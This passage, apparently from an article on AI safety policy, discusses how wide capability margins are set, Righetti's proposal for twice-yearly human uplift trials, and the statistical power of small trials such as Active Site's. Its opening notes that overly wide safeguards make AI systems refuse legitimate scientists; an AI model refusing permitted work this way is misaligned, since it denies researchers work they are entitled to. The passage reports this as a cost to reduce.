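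Margins that are too wide do harm because safeguards also block legitimate scientists, though Righetti argues that introducing safeguards early gives developers time to reduce mistaken refusals. A deeper problem is that nobody can measure the distance to a threshold without knowing where the threshold is. Anthropic dropped its fixed margin in 2024 partly because it could not predict that distance with confidence. A margin defined by a test result, such as the share of novices who complete a task, would be easier to check than one defined in compute or index points.

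Repeated trials, such as the twice-yearly ones Righetti recommends, would supply those results and gradually replace guesses about the threshold with measurements. Righetti suggests that, if the need became urgent, a continuous version could recruit new participants as new models came out. The cost of trials also looks better over time compared with that of benchmarks, which are cheap to rerun but lose much of their value for ruling out danger once models beat the experts, often within months.

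Running trials more often would not solve the problem of their small size. By the standard calculation, a trial needs about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Active Site's trial had about 77 in each group, enough for the same chance of detecting a rise of about 15 percentage points. Small trials every six months could therefore catch a sudden, large rise but would often miss a gradual one. Combining their results would help only partly, because each round would test different models. If the tasks and recruitment stayed the same, however, researchers could keep using earlier internet-only results as a baseline and assign more of the new participants to the latest models.
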